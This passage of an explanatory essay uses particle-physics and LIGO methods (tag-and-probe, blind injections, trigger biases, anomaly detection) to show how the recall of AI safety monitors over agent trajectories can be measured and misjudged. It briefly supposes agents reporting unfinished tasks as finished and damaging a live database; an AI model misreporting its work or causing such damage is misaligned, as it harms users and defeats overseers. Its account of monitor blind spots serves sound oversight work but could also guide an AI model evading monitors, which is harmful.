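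The same ratio works for AI monitors. Suppose two selectors screen the developer's 10 million trajectories, and reviewers check everything that either one flags. Selector A finds 90 real incidents and selector B finds 60, including 54 that A also found. With B as the reference, A caught 54 of 60 incidents, so its recall is about 90%, give or take 4 percentage points. If A's 90 incidents are 90% of the total, there were about 100. The two selectors found 96 different incidents, so both missed about four.

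To measure A's recall, reviewers only have to check the trajectories that B flagged, because the logs already show which of those A flagged too. They need to check A's other flags only if they also want the total.

The estimate assumes that A is just as likely to catch an incident that B missed as one that B caught. That fails when some incidents are harder for both. In the following invented case, half of the 100 incidents are obvious and half are subtle:

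| Incidents | Total | A finds | B finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 50 | 45 | 40 | 36 |
| Subtle | 50 | 15 | 10 | 3 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 50 | 39 |

The incidents B finds are mostly obvious ones, which A also finds easily. A finds 39 of B's 50 incidents, so its recall appears to be 78% when it is really 60%. Dividing the 60 incidents A found by 0.78 gives an estimated total of 77, but the true total is 100.

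A complete blind spot is worse, because it leaves no trace in the counts. Suppose another 100 incidents contain nothing that either selector can recognise. A still finds 90, B still finds 60 and 54 still overlap. The estimate stays at 100 when the true total is 200, and A's recall is 45% instead of 90%. (The error can also go the other way. Two selectors that specialise in different kinds of incident overlap very little, which makes both look worse than they are.)

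Physicists try to avoid this by pairing triggers that depend on different parts of the detector. Even then, the reference events may not include the cases that cause problems for the trigger being tested. *Calorimeter-Based Triggers at the ATLAS Detector for Searches for Supersymmetry* (2012) used muon-triggered events to check triggers that require jets and missing momentum, and noted that effects of mismeasured jets would not show up in that sample. Two AI monitors that read the same transcript are much less independent than a calorimeter and a muon chamber.

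### Tag-and-probe

A muon trigger needs a different test, because triggers that ignore muons record relatively few of them. Physicists again use the Z boson, whose mass they know very precisely, but this time they use one of its muons to test the trigger on the other. The procedure, called tag-and-probe, has three steps:

1. Find a muon that passes strict checks and set off the trigger by itself. This is the tag. In *Performance of the CMS muon trigger system in proton-proton collisions* (2021), it had to be isolated and have a sideways momentum above 26 GeV.
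2. Look for a second muon in the same event that, combined with the tag, gives the mass of a Z boson. This is the probe.
3. Count how often the probe satisfied the trigger too.

Because the trigger caught the tag, the experiment records the event even if the trigger misses the probe. Suppose a trigger catches each muon half the time, and 1,000 Z bosons decay into muon pairs. It catches both muons in 250 decays, one in 500, and neither in the remaining 250, which are lost. The 750 recorded events contain 1,500 muons, of which the trigger caught 1,000. Dividing 1,000 by 1,500 would give an efficiency of 67%. With tag-and-probe, each of the 1,000 caught muons serves as a tag, and 500 of them have a partner that the trigger also caught. This gives the correct efficiency of 50%, even though a quarter of the decays were never recorded.

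The same idea can test other parts of the experiment. *Commissioning and early physics analysis with the ATLAS and CMS experiments* (2010) describes a version in which the probe is a track in the inner detector, and physicists count how often the muon chambers also registered it. With enough Z bosons, they can count separately for each range of momentum and direction, and so find a weak spot in one part of the detector.

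Tau leptons are more difficult because most of them decay into sprays of particles that resemble ordinary jets. CMS therefore runs monitoring triggers that require a muon, which serves as the tag, and a tau candidate that meets exactly the same requirements as in the trigger under test. *High-level hadronic tau lepton triggers of the CMS experiment in proton-proton collisions* (2026) reports that, in simulation, the efficiencies measured this way agreed with those of the real triggers within the uncertainties. Z bosons alone provide little information about very energetic taus, so ATLAS also uses pairs of top quarks, which produce taus with higher momentum, according to *Performance of the ATLAS tau trigger in Run 3 and future prospects* (2026).

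Tag-and-probe can't reveal a fault that removes the whole event, including the tag. CMS had such a fault, mostly in 2017. *Performance of the CMS electromagnetic calorimeter in pp collisions* (2024) describes how a timing error in the calorimeter's readout assigned some large signals to the previous crossing. The trigger then accepted that earlier crossing. Because CMS doesn't let the trigger accept two crossings in a row, the experiment lost the event that had caused the signal.

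CMS measured this loss, called prefiring, using a small set of events that happened to be protected from it. The trigger may accept at most one of any three consecutive crossings. If it accepted an unrelated event three crossings before the real one, it can't accept either of the two in between, so an early signal there can't cause the real event to be lost. *Performance of the CMS Level-1 trigger in proton-proton collisions* (2020) reports that only about 0.1% of events are protected this way. Physicists can search these events for early signals large enough to have caused a loss under normal conditions. For Z bosons decaying into muons in 2017, *Luminosity determination using Z boson production at the CMS experiment* (2023) put the loss at 0.6% from a similar timing problem in the muon trigger and at most 0.2% from the calorimeter in normal running. CMS could measure these small losses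 only because it already knew what kind of fault to look for.

### Fake signals at LIGO

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space from events such as the merger of two black holes. Nobody had detected one before 2015, so physicists had no known signal to test their search on. The teams running the LIGO and Virgo detectors made their own test signals. They added many simulated waves to the recorded data, and the share that the search found at each distance gave its recall. They could also move the detectors' mirrors to imitate a passing wave, which tested the instruments as well as the software.

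Analysts normally knew when these tests took place, except in blind injections, where a few people secretly added a small number of signals, possibly none, and told the rest only after the search was over. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) describes blind injections as a way to test both the teams' procedures and their decisions about candidate signals. Planted test cases for AI monitors can also test both.

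An early exercise in 2007 exposed a weakness in the procedure. Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2010) report in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* that a fake merger signal happened to fall in a period of 30 to 40 minutes when earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking the Louisiana detector. An automatic quality rule excluded that period, which kept the signal off the main list of candidates. The signal did stand out when the teams took a planned second look at such periods, but by then the organisers had revealed that it was fake. The exercise therefore could not show whether the scientists would have trusted a candidate that their own rule had rejected.

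The best-known exercise began on 16 September 2010, when a strong signal appeared in both LIGO detectors. According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*, scientists on duty noticed it within about a minute and alerted partner telescopes. They knew the signal might be fake but had agreed to treat it as real.

They then had to work out how often noise alone could produce such a match. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes how they shifted the data from one detector in time relative to the other, so that any remaining match had to be an accident. They repeated this with enough different shifts to simulate 200,000 years of observation. These contained five accidental matches at least as strong as the signal, or one every 40,000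 years. Because such an accident could have turned up in any of the search's six categories, the overall rate was about one in 7,000 years. Seismometers, microphones and other sensors at the sites showed nothing that could explain the signal.

The teams wrote a paper announcing the first detection, a separate committee checked the work, and everyone voted to approve it. On 14 March 2011, in front of about 300 people, the organisers opened the envelope and revealed that the signal was an injection. The review *Gravitational Waves* (2012) calls the exercise extreme in the time and effort that went into the analysis and writing.

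The scientists had found the signal, estimated its significance and reached the right decision on the evidence they had, but they got some details of the source wrong. They thought that two black holes had merged, whereas the organisers had simulated a black hole and a neutron star, and they placed the merger in the wrong part of the sky. Both mistakes came from bugs in the software that created the fake signal, which used an outdated model of the wave and had a sign error at one detector. Once the teams allowed for these bugs, their analysis gave the right answers. A poor test result can therefore come from a faulty test signal rather than a faulty search.

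The exercise was a very poor measure of recall. That run contained only one fake merger, and a search with a recall of 5% would still find a single signal one time in twenty. The signal was also stronger than the teams expected to need to claim a detection, and everyone knew that a test was possible. The large numbers of simulated signals measured recall much better, but they could not test whether several hundred people would investigate a surprising result properly and agree on what to do about it.

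The teams used injections again after Advanced LIGO, the upgraded detector, picked up its first real mergers in 2015. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (2016) describes how they imitated each signal in the detectors and checked that their search could find the copies.

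## What goes wrong when data are selected before they are recorded?

Every method for measuring a trigger's losses needs some events that the trigger did not choose. If an experiment or an AI developer keeps no such events, its stored data can be misleading in several ways, and collecting more of the same data only makes the wrong answers look more precise. The examples below use invented numbers until the CMS timing fault, which is the first of the documented cases.

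### Missing cases and false patterns

Suppose the developer with 10 million runs a week saves storage by logging only runs longer than an hour, assuming that short runs are harmless. Of the week's 100 serious incidents, 60 happen in long runs, averaging three hours, and 40 in short runs, averaging 15 minutes. The log then contains 60 incidents in runs averaging three hours, when there were actually 100 in runs averaging 1.9 hours. Anyone who studies the log will conclude that serious incidents happen in long runs. This seems to confirm the developer's assumption, but only because the short runs were never logged.

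Statisticians call data truncated when cases outside some limit are missing entirely, with no record of how many there were. Censored data are less of a problem because the analyst knows that a case exists, though not its details. If the developer logged even one line for each short run, they would know how many runs nobody could examine.

Selection can also make two unrelated things correlated in the recorded data. This is Berkson's bias, named after the statistician Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital patients in 1946. Suppose the developer logs every run in which the agent has administrator rights, plus any other run that the monitor flags. One run in 100,000 contains an incident, whether or not the agent has those rights. The monitor flags 90% of incidents and 0.1% of harmless runs, as before.

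| | All runs | Incidents | Logged runs | Logged incidents | Rate in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator rights | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| No such rights | 9,000,000 | 90 | 9,081 | 81 | 1 in 112 |

The log contains every harmless run with administrator rights but only one in a thousand of the harmless runs without them. As a result, incidents look almost 900 times as common in runs without the rights as in runs with them, and a developer who believed this might grant the rights more freely. Counting the unlogged runs would expose the error, since 81 incidents in 9 million runs is close to the true rate.

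Physicists met a related problem at CERN's Intersecting Storage Rings, the first proton collider. Early experiments studied jets by recording collisions in which a single particle came out sideways with high momentum. Darriulat (2012), in *Large-transverse-momentum processes*, explains how this "trigger bias" distorted the results. Energetic jets are much rarer than weak ones, so a particle with a given momentum probably came from a weak jet and carried nearly all of the jet's momentum.

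Suppose 10,000 jets have a momentum of 6 GeV and 100 have 10 GeV, and the trigger requires one particle above 5 GeV. If 2% of the weaker jets and 30% of the stronger ones contain such a particle, the experiment records 200 weak jets and 30 strong ones. Nearly all the recorded jets then consist mostly of one particle, although very few jets are really like that. Darriulat's remedy is to trigger on the total sideways energy instead. (A selection can even carve a false peak into smooth data, which is a particular danger for anomaly searches.)

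### Learning only from what the monitor flags

Doctors often give the definitive test for a disease only to patients whose screening test was positive. Cases the screening missed therefore go uncounted, which makes the screening look better than it is. This is called verification bias, and it affects any team that mostly reviews what its monitor flags.

Suppose a fairly common problem, such as agents reporting unfinished tasks as finished, occurs in 100,000 of the 10 million runs. The monitor flags 100,000 runs, of which 60,000 are real cases, so its recall is 60%. Reviewers read random samples of 500 flagged runs and 500 unflagged runs, and find 300 real cases in the first sample and two in the second.

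The monitor's estimated recall is 60% when each inspected run is weighted by the number of runs it represents. Each inspected flagged run represents 200 runs, and each inspected unflagged run represents 19,800, so the 300 caught cases and 2 missed cases in the sample represent 60,000 caught and 39,600 missed. This estimate is rough because it relies on only two missed cases, and one standard error either way gives a range of 47% to 84%. It is still much closer to the truth than the 99% recall calculated from the unweighted counts (300 of 302).

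For serious incidents, even this correction fails. The monitor misses 10 of them a week among almost 10 million unflagged runs, so a team that reads 500 of those runs will almost never find one. The team would measure a recall of 100%, and would usually do so even if the monitor missed 1,000 incidents a week.

Some decisions can't be checked afterwards because they prevent the outcome that would show whether they were right. For example, a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid a loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

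Suppose agents make 1,000 requests for access to a live customer database. Staff approve 800 and refuse 200, and eight of the approved runs (1%) do damage. The developer trains a model on the approved requests to predict damage. The refused requests look much the same in the records, so the model predicts a 1% damage rate for them too, and the developer expects about ten damaging runs if staff approve all 1,000.

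However, the staff also knew things that weren't in the requests, such as which projects were in trouble, and they had refused the most dangerous requests. If 20% of the refused runs would have done damage, approving everything would cause 48 damaging runs. Reading more transcripts can't reveal this, because the refused runs never took place. The developer could find out by running a random sample of them on a copy of the database, where damage doesn't matter.

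Retraining a monitor on its own flags can make it miss more incidents. Suppose the first monitor flags 90 of 100 incidents, reviewers confirm all 90, and the ten it missed go into the training data as examples of harmless behaviour. If the next monitor catches 90% of the incidents labelled as such in the training data and none of those labelled harmless, it catches 81. If this repeats with 100 new incidents each time, the monitor catches 53 after five retrainings and 31 after ten.

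The developer may not notice, because every version scores 90% on test data labelled in the same way. Real monitors would probably decline more slowly, since a model can sometimes recognise an incident that resembles ones it has learned, even if similar examples were mislabelled. To break the loop, developers have to add incidents that the monitor did not help choose, from random samples, users' reports or planted test cases.

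### The CMS timing fault

In 2016 and 2017, a fault called prefiring made the CMS trigger accept the wrong crossing and lose good events. *Performance of the CMS Level-1 trigger in proton-proton collisions* attributes the fault to radiation, which made the calorimeter's crystals less transparent and gradually shifted the timing of their signals, most of all in the crystals closest to the beams.

CMS measured this timing shift regularly and corrected for it when reconstructing stored events, but not in the trigger. The stored data could therefore look properly timed while the trigger assigned more and more signals to the wrong crossing. When Level-1 accepted the wrong crossing, the high-level trigger usually found nothing interesting in it and rejected it, so much of the evidence was lost. CMS did not recognise the problem until early 2018.

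The loss also varied widely between types of event. It was well under 1% for Z bosons decaying into muons. A search for Higgs bosons that decay into invisible particles depends on finding two energetic jets close to the direction of the beams, and its correction for the loss rose from about 1% when the jets had a combined mass of 200 GeV to as much as 20% above 3,500 GeV. Averaging the loss over all events would have hidden this increase, because such energetic pairs are rare.

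CMS could use the few protected events to measure the loss only because the record of every accepted crossing includes Level-1's results for the two crossings before it and the two after.

This allowed physicists to correct totals, but not to recover the lost events. A corrected total is good enough for measuring how often something happens, but it can't show what happened in a particular collision or agent run.

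CMS then corrected the timing in the calorimeter's own electronics. According to *Development of the CMS detector for the CERN LHC Run 3* (2023), CMS updated the settings at every scheduled technical stop during 2018 because the crystals were still changing.

### How the ISR missed the J/psi

The J/psi is a particle made of a charm quark and its antiquark. Physicists at two American laboratories, Brookhaven and SLAC, discovered it in November 1974, and the discovery convinced the remaining doubters that quarks were real. By then the ISR, which had enough energy to make J/psi particles, had been running for more than three years.

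Part of the problem was a wrong extrapolation from older data, which covered only low sideways momentum. In those data, the number of particles fell by a factor of about 400 with each extra GeV of sideways momentum. Darriulat recalls that the whole ISR programme was based on the assumption that particles would fly forward, close to the beams. In 1972 and 1973, three teams found that energetic pions, the most common product of proton collisions, came out sideways far more often than the extrapolation predicted. *How hadron collider experiments contributed to the development of QCD* (Tannenbaum, 2018) cites one team's measurement at high sideways momentum, where the number fell by a factor of only about 11 per GeV.

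This was an important discovery about the inside of the proton, but the extra pions also swamped the electrons and muons that a J/psi can decay into. The physicist Michael Albrow describes the consequences in *Physics in collision* (2011). One experiment already had suitable electron detectors on both sides of the collision point, but its spark chambers could record only ten collisions a second, so the team had to raise its trigger threshold to 1.5 GeV. A J/psi at rest gives each of its two electrons about 1.55 GeV, and Albrow judges that the threshold was just too high. Another team was looking for single muons and had a detector on only one side, which was bad at catching pairs. That team gave up partly because of the pions.

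The threshold was not the only cause. Albrow writes that there is no single answer, and that few people at the time would have argued for looking for a narrow peak in electron or muon pairs. A later ISR experiment had recorded about a dozen J/psi events by the end of 1974, but they came too late and were not clear enough to claim a discovery. Evans and Jenni (2021), in *Discovery machines*, put more weight on the detectors, and regret that CERN did not have more complete ones with electron triggers sooner. All these accounts were written decades later, but they are consistent with each other. The experiments had budgeted for a background that nobody had measured, and when it turned out to be much larger, they had to give up part of the region where the new particle was.

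### Particles that decay too late

LHC triggers are also designed on the assumption that new particles decay almost at once. Many theories predict particles that travel centimetres or metres first. The CMS Collaboration's *Strategy and performance of the CMS long-lived particle trigger program* (2026) explains that standard triggers are usually inadequate for these particles. Standard triggers look for tracks that start at the collision point, because searching for tracks that could start anywhere involves many more combinations and takes much longer.

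CMS has added several triggers for such particles since 2022:

- Some use the calorimeters to find jets that arrive late or start in the wrong place. One requires the jets' combined sideways momentum to exceed only 170 GeV, compared with 430 GeV for an older type of displaced-jet trigger, so lighter particles have a better chance of passing.
- Some look for a shower of hundreds of hits in the muon chambers with no track or jet leading to it. A neutral particle could cause this by decaying beyond the calorimeters.

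CMS also runs triggers during crossings in which no protons meet, when nothing new should be happening in the detector.

In a run in October 2024, the long-lived particle triggers together kept 586 full events a second, 389 of which no other CMS trigger would have kept. In scouting, where CMS stores only summaries, the figures were 4,200 and 3,800. The triggers therefore mostly record collisions that CMS would otherwise have lost. Nobody has found any of the predicted long-lived particles, so physicists have to estimate how many more of them the triggers would record by simulating particular theories, and the accuracy of each estimate depends on the theory behind it.

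### The ozone readings NASA did not delete

According to a popular story, NASA's satellites measured the hole in the Antarctic ozone layer for years while its computers discarded the readings as impossible. In the version in *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, NASA scientists told a computer to ignore readings outside the expected range and discovered the low values only when they went back through the records.

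Bhartia and McPeters, who both worked on the data at NASA, correct this story in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018). The software calculated the amount of ozone by comparing each measurement with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units. (A hundred units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick.) The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt adds in *What did NASA know?* (2017) that the software flagged any result below 180 units because it could not calculate such low values reliably. The flag kept those results out of the analysis, but the data remained on file.

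In October 1983, ozone over Antarctica fell so low that the number of flags rose sharply. NASA was about nine months behind in processing, so it reached these data only in the summer of 1984. Bhartia and McPeters write that the team noticed the problem within hours and analysed it within days. The team first suspected the ageing satellite but ruled that out. It then compared the readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300 units, roughly twice the satellite's values.

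The station's figures were wrong because, as Schmidt explains, its staff had read the wrong channels on their instrument. They still cast doubt on the satellite data because the station had always been a trusted source. In October 1984 the station supplied new data that agreed with the satellite. NASA's team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference that December, five months before British scientists announced the ozone loss in *Nature*. The team corrected the calculation by extending the standard profiles below 200 units, and later work showed that the resulting maps were roughly right.

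Joseph Farman, who led the British work, was more critical of NASA. In an interview that a reader quoted in a comment below Schmidt's article, he recalled that the software had flagged about 70% of that October's data and that nobody had been told. The December summary supports NASA's version, at least on timing, and Farman agreed that NASA had not deleted anything. NASA could have known sooner, though. The British team wrote to it in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm low readings at their station, but the letter went to a centre that did not handle the satellite data.

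### The neutron stars behind a glitch

On 17 August 2017, gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars, the very dense remains of exploded stars, reached Earth. *GW170817* (Abbott et al., 2017) describes how LIGO nearly missed the signal at one of its two detectors. The signal lasted about 100 seconds, and 1.1 seconds before it ended, a burst of noise lasting less than 5 milliseconds overloaded part of the Livingston detector. Such glitches happen every few hours at each LIGO site, and automatic checks are designed to reject them. The search therefore reported a signal only at the Hanford detector, even though the signal at Livingston was about 40% stronger.

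LIGO had stored the Livingston data, including the glitch. When scientists plotted the data, they could see the signal's rising track through the noise. They blanked out the glitch, ran the search again and found the match. To check that removing the glitch had not distorted their measurements, they also added simulated signals to other data with similar glitches, and recovered the simulated signals' properties to well within the uncertainties.

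Researchers used data from both LIGO detectors and Virgo to narrow the source down to 31 square degrees of sky, and telescopes found light from the merger. *Improving the Detection of Gravitational-Wave Signals in Real Time* (2025) reports that the map of this area took 5 hours and 14 minutes to produce because of the glitch. Most telescopes therefore missed any light that faded within the first few hours, even though LIGO had stored its own data.

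*Realtime search for compact binary mergers* (2020) describes how newer software, run on the same data, removed the glitch automatically. A separate quality flag still prevented a match between the two LIGO detectors, but the software reported the event anyway because a new method let it accept a strong enough signal from one detector alone.

### What made the repairs possible

NASA and LIGO stored their measurements before filtering them, so people could undo the filter's mistakes. The triggers at CMS and the ISR selected events before storage, so the events they rejected could not be recovered. Colliders can sometimes make up for this by running again, and later ISR experiments did see the J/psi clearly, but LIGO could not have observed the same neutron star merger a second time.

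Somebody also needs a reason to look at what the filter rejected. At NASA, the reason was a jump in the number of flags, which is about the easiest thing for a filter to record. At LIGO, the reasons were a strong signal at Hanford and a burst of gamma rays that a satellite detected 1.7 seconds after the merger. Data from a second source can also be misleading, as the South Pole station's were for several months.

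*Low-Latency Gravitational Wave Alerts for Multi-Messenger Astronomy* (2019) reports that alert experts, rather than automated procedures, rescued two other real events during the same observing run. One arrived during routine maintenance at Hanford, and the other while the calibration was off. This took a lot of work because staff had to check every candidate before sending an alert, and they rejected about half.

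Even stored data may be too coarse to settle the question. In the late 1960s, the physicist Leon Lederman's team at Brookhaven measured pairs of muons by how far they penetrated layers of iron and concrete. Tannenbaum recounts that the team's 1970 paper reported "no forcing evidence of any resonant structure", or no clear sign of a new particle, but added that a particle with a mass near 3.5 GeV could explain part of the data. Some younger members proposed a follow-up experiment that September, but it never started. Four years later, another team at Brookhaven discovered the J/psi, a particle with a mass of 3.1 GeV.

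## Can anomaly detection find something nobody has described?

Physicists design nearly every selection on a trigger menu for a particular signal, such as an isolated muon above 24 GeV, so the menu can miss signals nobody planned for. At the ISR, a threshold that seemed sensible at the time was one reason physicists missed the J/psi. Anomaly detection instead ranks events by an anomaly score, which measures how much each event differs from ordinary data. Computing the score doesn't require a description of the signal.

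An anomaly can be an outlier or an overdensity. An outlier is a single item unlike the rest, such as a million-dollar payment from an account that normally pays for groceries. An overdensity is a group of individually unremarkable items that occur more often than expected, such as 300 payments of $9,900 in one week. *The LHC Olympics 2020* (Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues, 2021) points out that anomaly detection in industry usually targets outliers, while searches for new particles target overdensities. A single collision often contains no useful information, because known processes can produce one just like it.

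### Outliers: data that compress badly

The usual tool for finding outliers is an autoencoder, a neural network in two halves. The encoder f turns each item x, a list of numbers, into a much shorter list, and the decoder g tries to rebuild the original from it. Both halves train together on ordinary data to make the rebuilding error as small as possible:

loss = average of ‖g(f(x)) − x‖² over the training data

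The double bars mean that the differences between the rebuilt and original numbers are squared and added up. The anomaly score of a new item is the same error for that item alone:

score(x) = ‖g(f(x)) − x‖²

The short list can't hold everything, so the network has to rely on regularities in the ordinary data. When an item breaks those regularities, the network's output for it is wrong.

Suppose each event consists of the energies of two jets, which are normally almost equal. An autoencoder could store only their average and use it for both. For jets of 50 and 52 GeV it stores 51, and the score is 1² + 1² = 2. For jets of 80 and 20 GeV it stores 50, and the score is 30² + 30² = 1,800. However, two jets of 5,000 GeV each would score zero even if nobody had ever seen such energies, because they fit the pattern perfectly. (A more complicated network might rebuild them badly, but nothing guarantees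 it.)

*Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (2025) describes an autoencoder that CMS has used on real jets. The input is the momentum of 100 particles in a jet, measured in three directions, and the encoder reduces these 300 numbers to 12. Twelve numbers can store only four particles exactly, but in ordinary jets the network also recovered the seventh particle, so it must have learned how the particles in a jet are related. Its reconstructions were visibly worse for simulated jets from hypothetical new particles.

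This network is a variational autoencoder. For each of the 12 numbers, its encoder gives a mean μ and a spread σ, and the training loss includes a penalty if these stray from 0 and 1:

penalty = ½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

CMS gives the penalty a weight of one half and includes it in the anomaly score. A jet can therefore score highly because the network rebuilds it badly, because its compressed form is unusual, or for both reasons.

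### Overdensities: telling two mixtures apart

CWoLa, short for "classification without labels", needs two sets of events, one of which may contain a larger share of signal. Nobody knows which individual events are signal, so physicists train a classifier to guess which set each event came from. The best classifier for that task is also the best one for finding the signal.

To see why, write s(x) for the probability that a signal event has the properties x, and b(x) for the same probability for a background event. If the two sets contain shares f₁ and f₂ of signal, the properties occur in them with probabilities

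p₁(x) = f₁ s(x) + (1 − f₁) b(x)

p₂(x) = f₂ s(x) + (1 − f₂) b(x)

A perfectly trained classifier ranks events by p₁/p₂. Dividing both lines by b(x), and writing r for s(x)/b(x), gives

p₁/p₂ = (f₁ r + 1 − f₁) ÷ (f₂ r + 1 − f₂)

The slope of this ratio as r increases is (f₁ − f₂) ÷ (f₂ r + 1 − f₂)², which is positive whenever f₁ is larger than f₂. Ranking events by p₁/p₂ therefore gives the same order as ranking them by r, and no score separates signal from background better than r. The classifier learns this ranking without labelled examples and without knowing f₁ or f₂. If the two shares are equal, the slope is zero and the ratio can't distinguish signal from background.

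Suppose each set has 10,000 events, with 100 signal events in the first and none in the second. Half of the signal events have a jet with three prongs (narrow streams within the spray), but only 2% of background events do. The first set then has 50 + 198 = 248 events with such a jet, and the second has 200. The classifier learns that an event with a three-pronged jet is more likely to come from the first set, and keeping only those events raises the share of signal in that set from 1% to 20%.

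With 10 signal events instead of 100, the counts would be about 205 and 200. Chance alone makes two such counts differ by about 20, so the classifier would mostly learn noise.

When the signal is a new particle, physicists can use mass to make the two sets. The jets from the particle's decay have a combined mass close to its own, so the signal falls in a narrow range of masses, while the background is spread smoothly over all masses. CWoLa Hunting compares events in a mass window with events in the sidebands just above and below it. Nobody knows the right window in advance, so CMS repeated the training in 12 partly overlapping windows.

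The derivation assumes that the background looks the same in both sets. Some jet properties change with mass, though, so the classifier might separate the window from the sidebands with no signal present. *Classifying Anomalies THrough Outer Density Estimation (CATHODE)* (2021) deals with this in three steps:

1. Train a generative model on the sidebands, so that it learns how the other properties of background events vary with mass.
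2. Use the model to generate synthetic background events with masses inside the window. CMS made four for every real event.
3. Train a classifier to tell the real events in the window from the synthetic ones.

If the synthetic events are accurate, the real events can differ from them systematically only by containing a signal. The score then ranks events correctly whatever the signal is, which is why *Combining Resonant and Tail-based Anomaly Detection* (2023) calls this ratio the ideal detector for a search that assumes no particular theory.

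An autoencoder can flag a single outlier, but it can't find a signal whose events each look ordinary, however many there are. CWoLa and CATHODE can find such a signal if there is enough of it and physicists can divide the data so that one part contains more of it than the other.

### A blind test with three boxes

Both kinds of method faced a blind test in 2020, when the organisers of the LHC Olympics gave physicists three "black boxes" of simulated collisions. They asked entrants whether each box contained a new particle and, if so, what its properties were. To practise on, entrants had a million background events and 100,000 signal events, in which a 3.5 TeV particle decayed into two lighter ones. (A TeV is 1,000 GeV.)

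| Box | Contents | Blind answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A million events, including 834 from a 3.8 TeV particle with the same kind of decay as in the practice data | 4 of 9 entries gave roughly the right mass |
| 2 | A million background events and no signal | 4 entries reported a particle, at 4.2, 4.6, 4.8 and 5 TeV; 1 reported none |
| 3 | Background plus 3,200 events from a 4.2 TeV particle that decays in two different ways | 4 entries reported something else; 1 reported no signal |

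The result for the first box is a success, because the organisers had chosen the number of signal events so that a simple search for a peak would show nothing significant. But only one of the four correct entries also got the other properties right. Another of the four came from an ordinary classifier trained on the practice signal, and its author later wrote that it might not have captured any real signal. The classifier also had an advantage that a search for the unknown would lack, because the decay had the same form as in the practice data.

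The second box shows how easily these methods produce false alarms. All four false particles were at high masses, where events are so scarce that a few extra can look like a peak.

The third box was deliberately hard. It had 1,200 signal events with two jets and 2,000 with three, and an analysis that found only one of these groups would not have seen a significant excess. Its particle still had a well-defined mass and left only visible particles behind. After the answers came out, several teams improved their methods and reported a particle in the first box, at masses from about 3.5 to 3.9 TeV, but nobody found the one in the third.

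All the successful entries first reduced each event's full list of particles to a few quantities that physicists already considered informative. They therefore still relied on some idea of where a new particle would show up.

### Five methods on real collisions

CMS applied both families to data from 2016 to 2018 in its first machine-learning search for unspecified particles, *Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions* (2024). CMS assumed that a particle with a mass of 1.8 to 6 TeV decays into two much lighter ones, each of which produces a single jet with an unusual internal structure. Besides the autoencoder, CWoLa Hunting and CATHODE, CMS used two hybrids. Tag N' Train uses an autoencoder on one jet to pick better training examples of the other. QUAK uses simulated signals as a rough guide to what an interesting anomaly looks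 like.

CATHODE kept the most anomalous 1% of events. CWoLa Hunting and Tag N' Train also kept 1% at lower masses, but up to 5% at higher masses, where events are scarcer. The autoencoder kept 10%. CMS then looked for a peak in the masses of the jet pairs that each method kept.

The search found no excess above 3 sigma, or three times the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Physicists usually require 5 sigma to claim a discovery. The largest excess was 2.9 sigma at 2.3 TeV, from a version of CATHODE that also used a score for bottom quarks. The standard version found 2.2 sigma at the same mass, but the two versions share most of their inputs, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

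To find out what the methods could have detected, CMS mixed simulated signals into the data and repeated the whole analysis. A selection changes the significance of an excess by the factor

improvement = recall ÷ √(false positive rate)

because the signal shrinks in proportion to recall, while chance fluctuations in the background shrink only with the square root of what remains. With thresholds that kept 1% of the background, CATHODE and QUAK each kept about half of a simulated signal with two-pronged jets. That is an improvement of 0.5 ÷ √0.01 = 5, enough to turn a 1-sigma excess into a discovery. The autoencoder kept 12%, for an improvement of only 1.2.

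On a signal with three-pronged jets, each method kept 20 to 40% of the events, often different ones, so running several methods covers more than running only the best one.

CMS compared these methods with an inclusive search, which looks for a peak in all jet pairs without selecting on their structure. For one signal, with six prongs in each jet, the best anomaly method could have discovered the particle at a production rate 6.4 times lower than the inclusive search needed.

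But in the limits CMS tabulated, even the best anomaly method did worse than the inclusive search for 7 of 22 simulated signals at 3 TeV and 11 of 21 at 5 TeV. In most of these cases, at least one of the two jets looked much like an ordinary jet, so the selection removed a lot of signal without removing enough background to make up for it.

Conventional selections carry a similar risk when they are aimed at the wrong signal. A selection designed for two-pronged jets did better than the inclusive search on a two-pronged signal but considerably worse on a three-pronged one, and a three-prong selection showed the reverse. Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, describes such a mismatch as markedly worse than doing nothing. A selection aimed at the right signal was still the most sensitive method. An earlier CMS search designed for one of the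 benchmark particles set much stricter limits on it than any anomaly method. Anomaly detection is therefore most useful for the many signals that nobody has designed a search for.

### Finding the top quark without labels

Methods that work on simulated signals may not work on real particles, so CMS tried to rediscover the top quark, which physicists have known about since 1995. Events with pairs of top quarks made up about 1% of the sample near the top quark's mass. CMS used the mass of one jet to divide the events into two sets, trained a classifier on the other jet, and kept the 0.1% of events with the most anomalous scores.

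A simple estimate put the top quark signal at more than 10 sigma with mass windows of 105 to 220 GeV and 145 to 250 GeV. The best classifier was trained without labelled examples, but its improvement factor was only about 15% lower than that of one trained on labelled simulations. By checking which inputs affected the scores most, CMS could also work out that it had found jets with a mass of about 173 GeV, three prongs and a bottom quark, which is a good description of a top quark.

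With a window of 65 to 150 GeV, which is poorly aligned with the top quark's mass, the classifier did not learn to recognise top quarks at all. The signal was the same, but the two sets no longer differed enough in their share of it. CMS also chose inputs that it knew would work well for top quarks, and 1% is a much larger share of signal than the 834 in a million of the LHC Olympics.

No one has found a new elementary particle at the LHC since the Higgs boson in 2012, so every success of these methods so far has involved a known or simulated particle.

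### Anomaly triggers that run live

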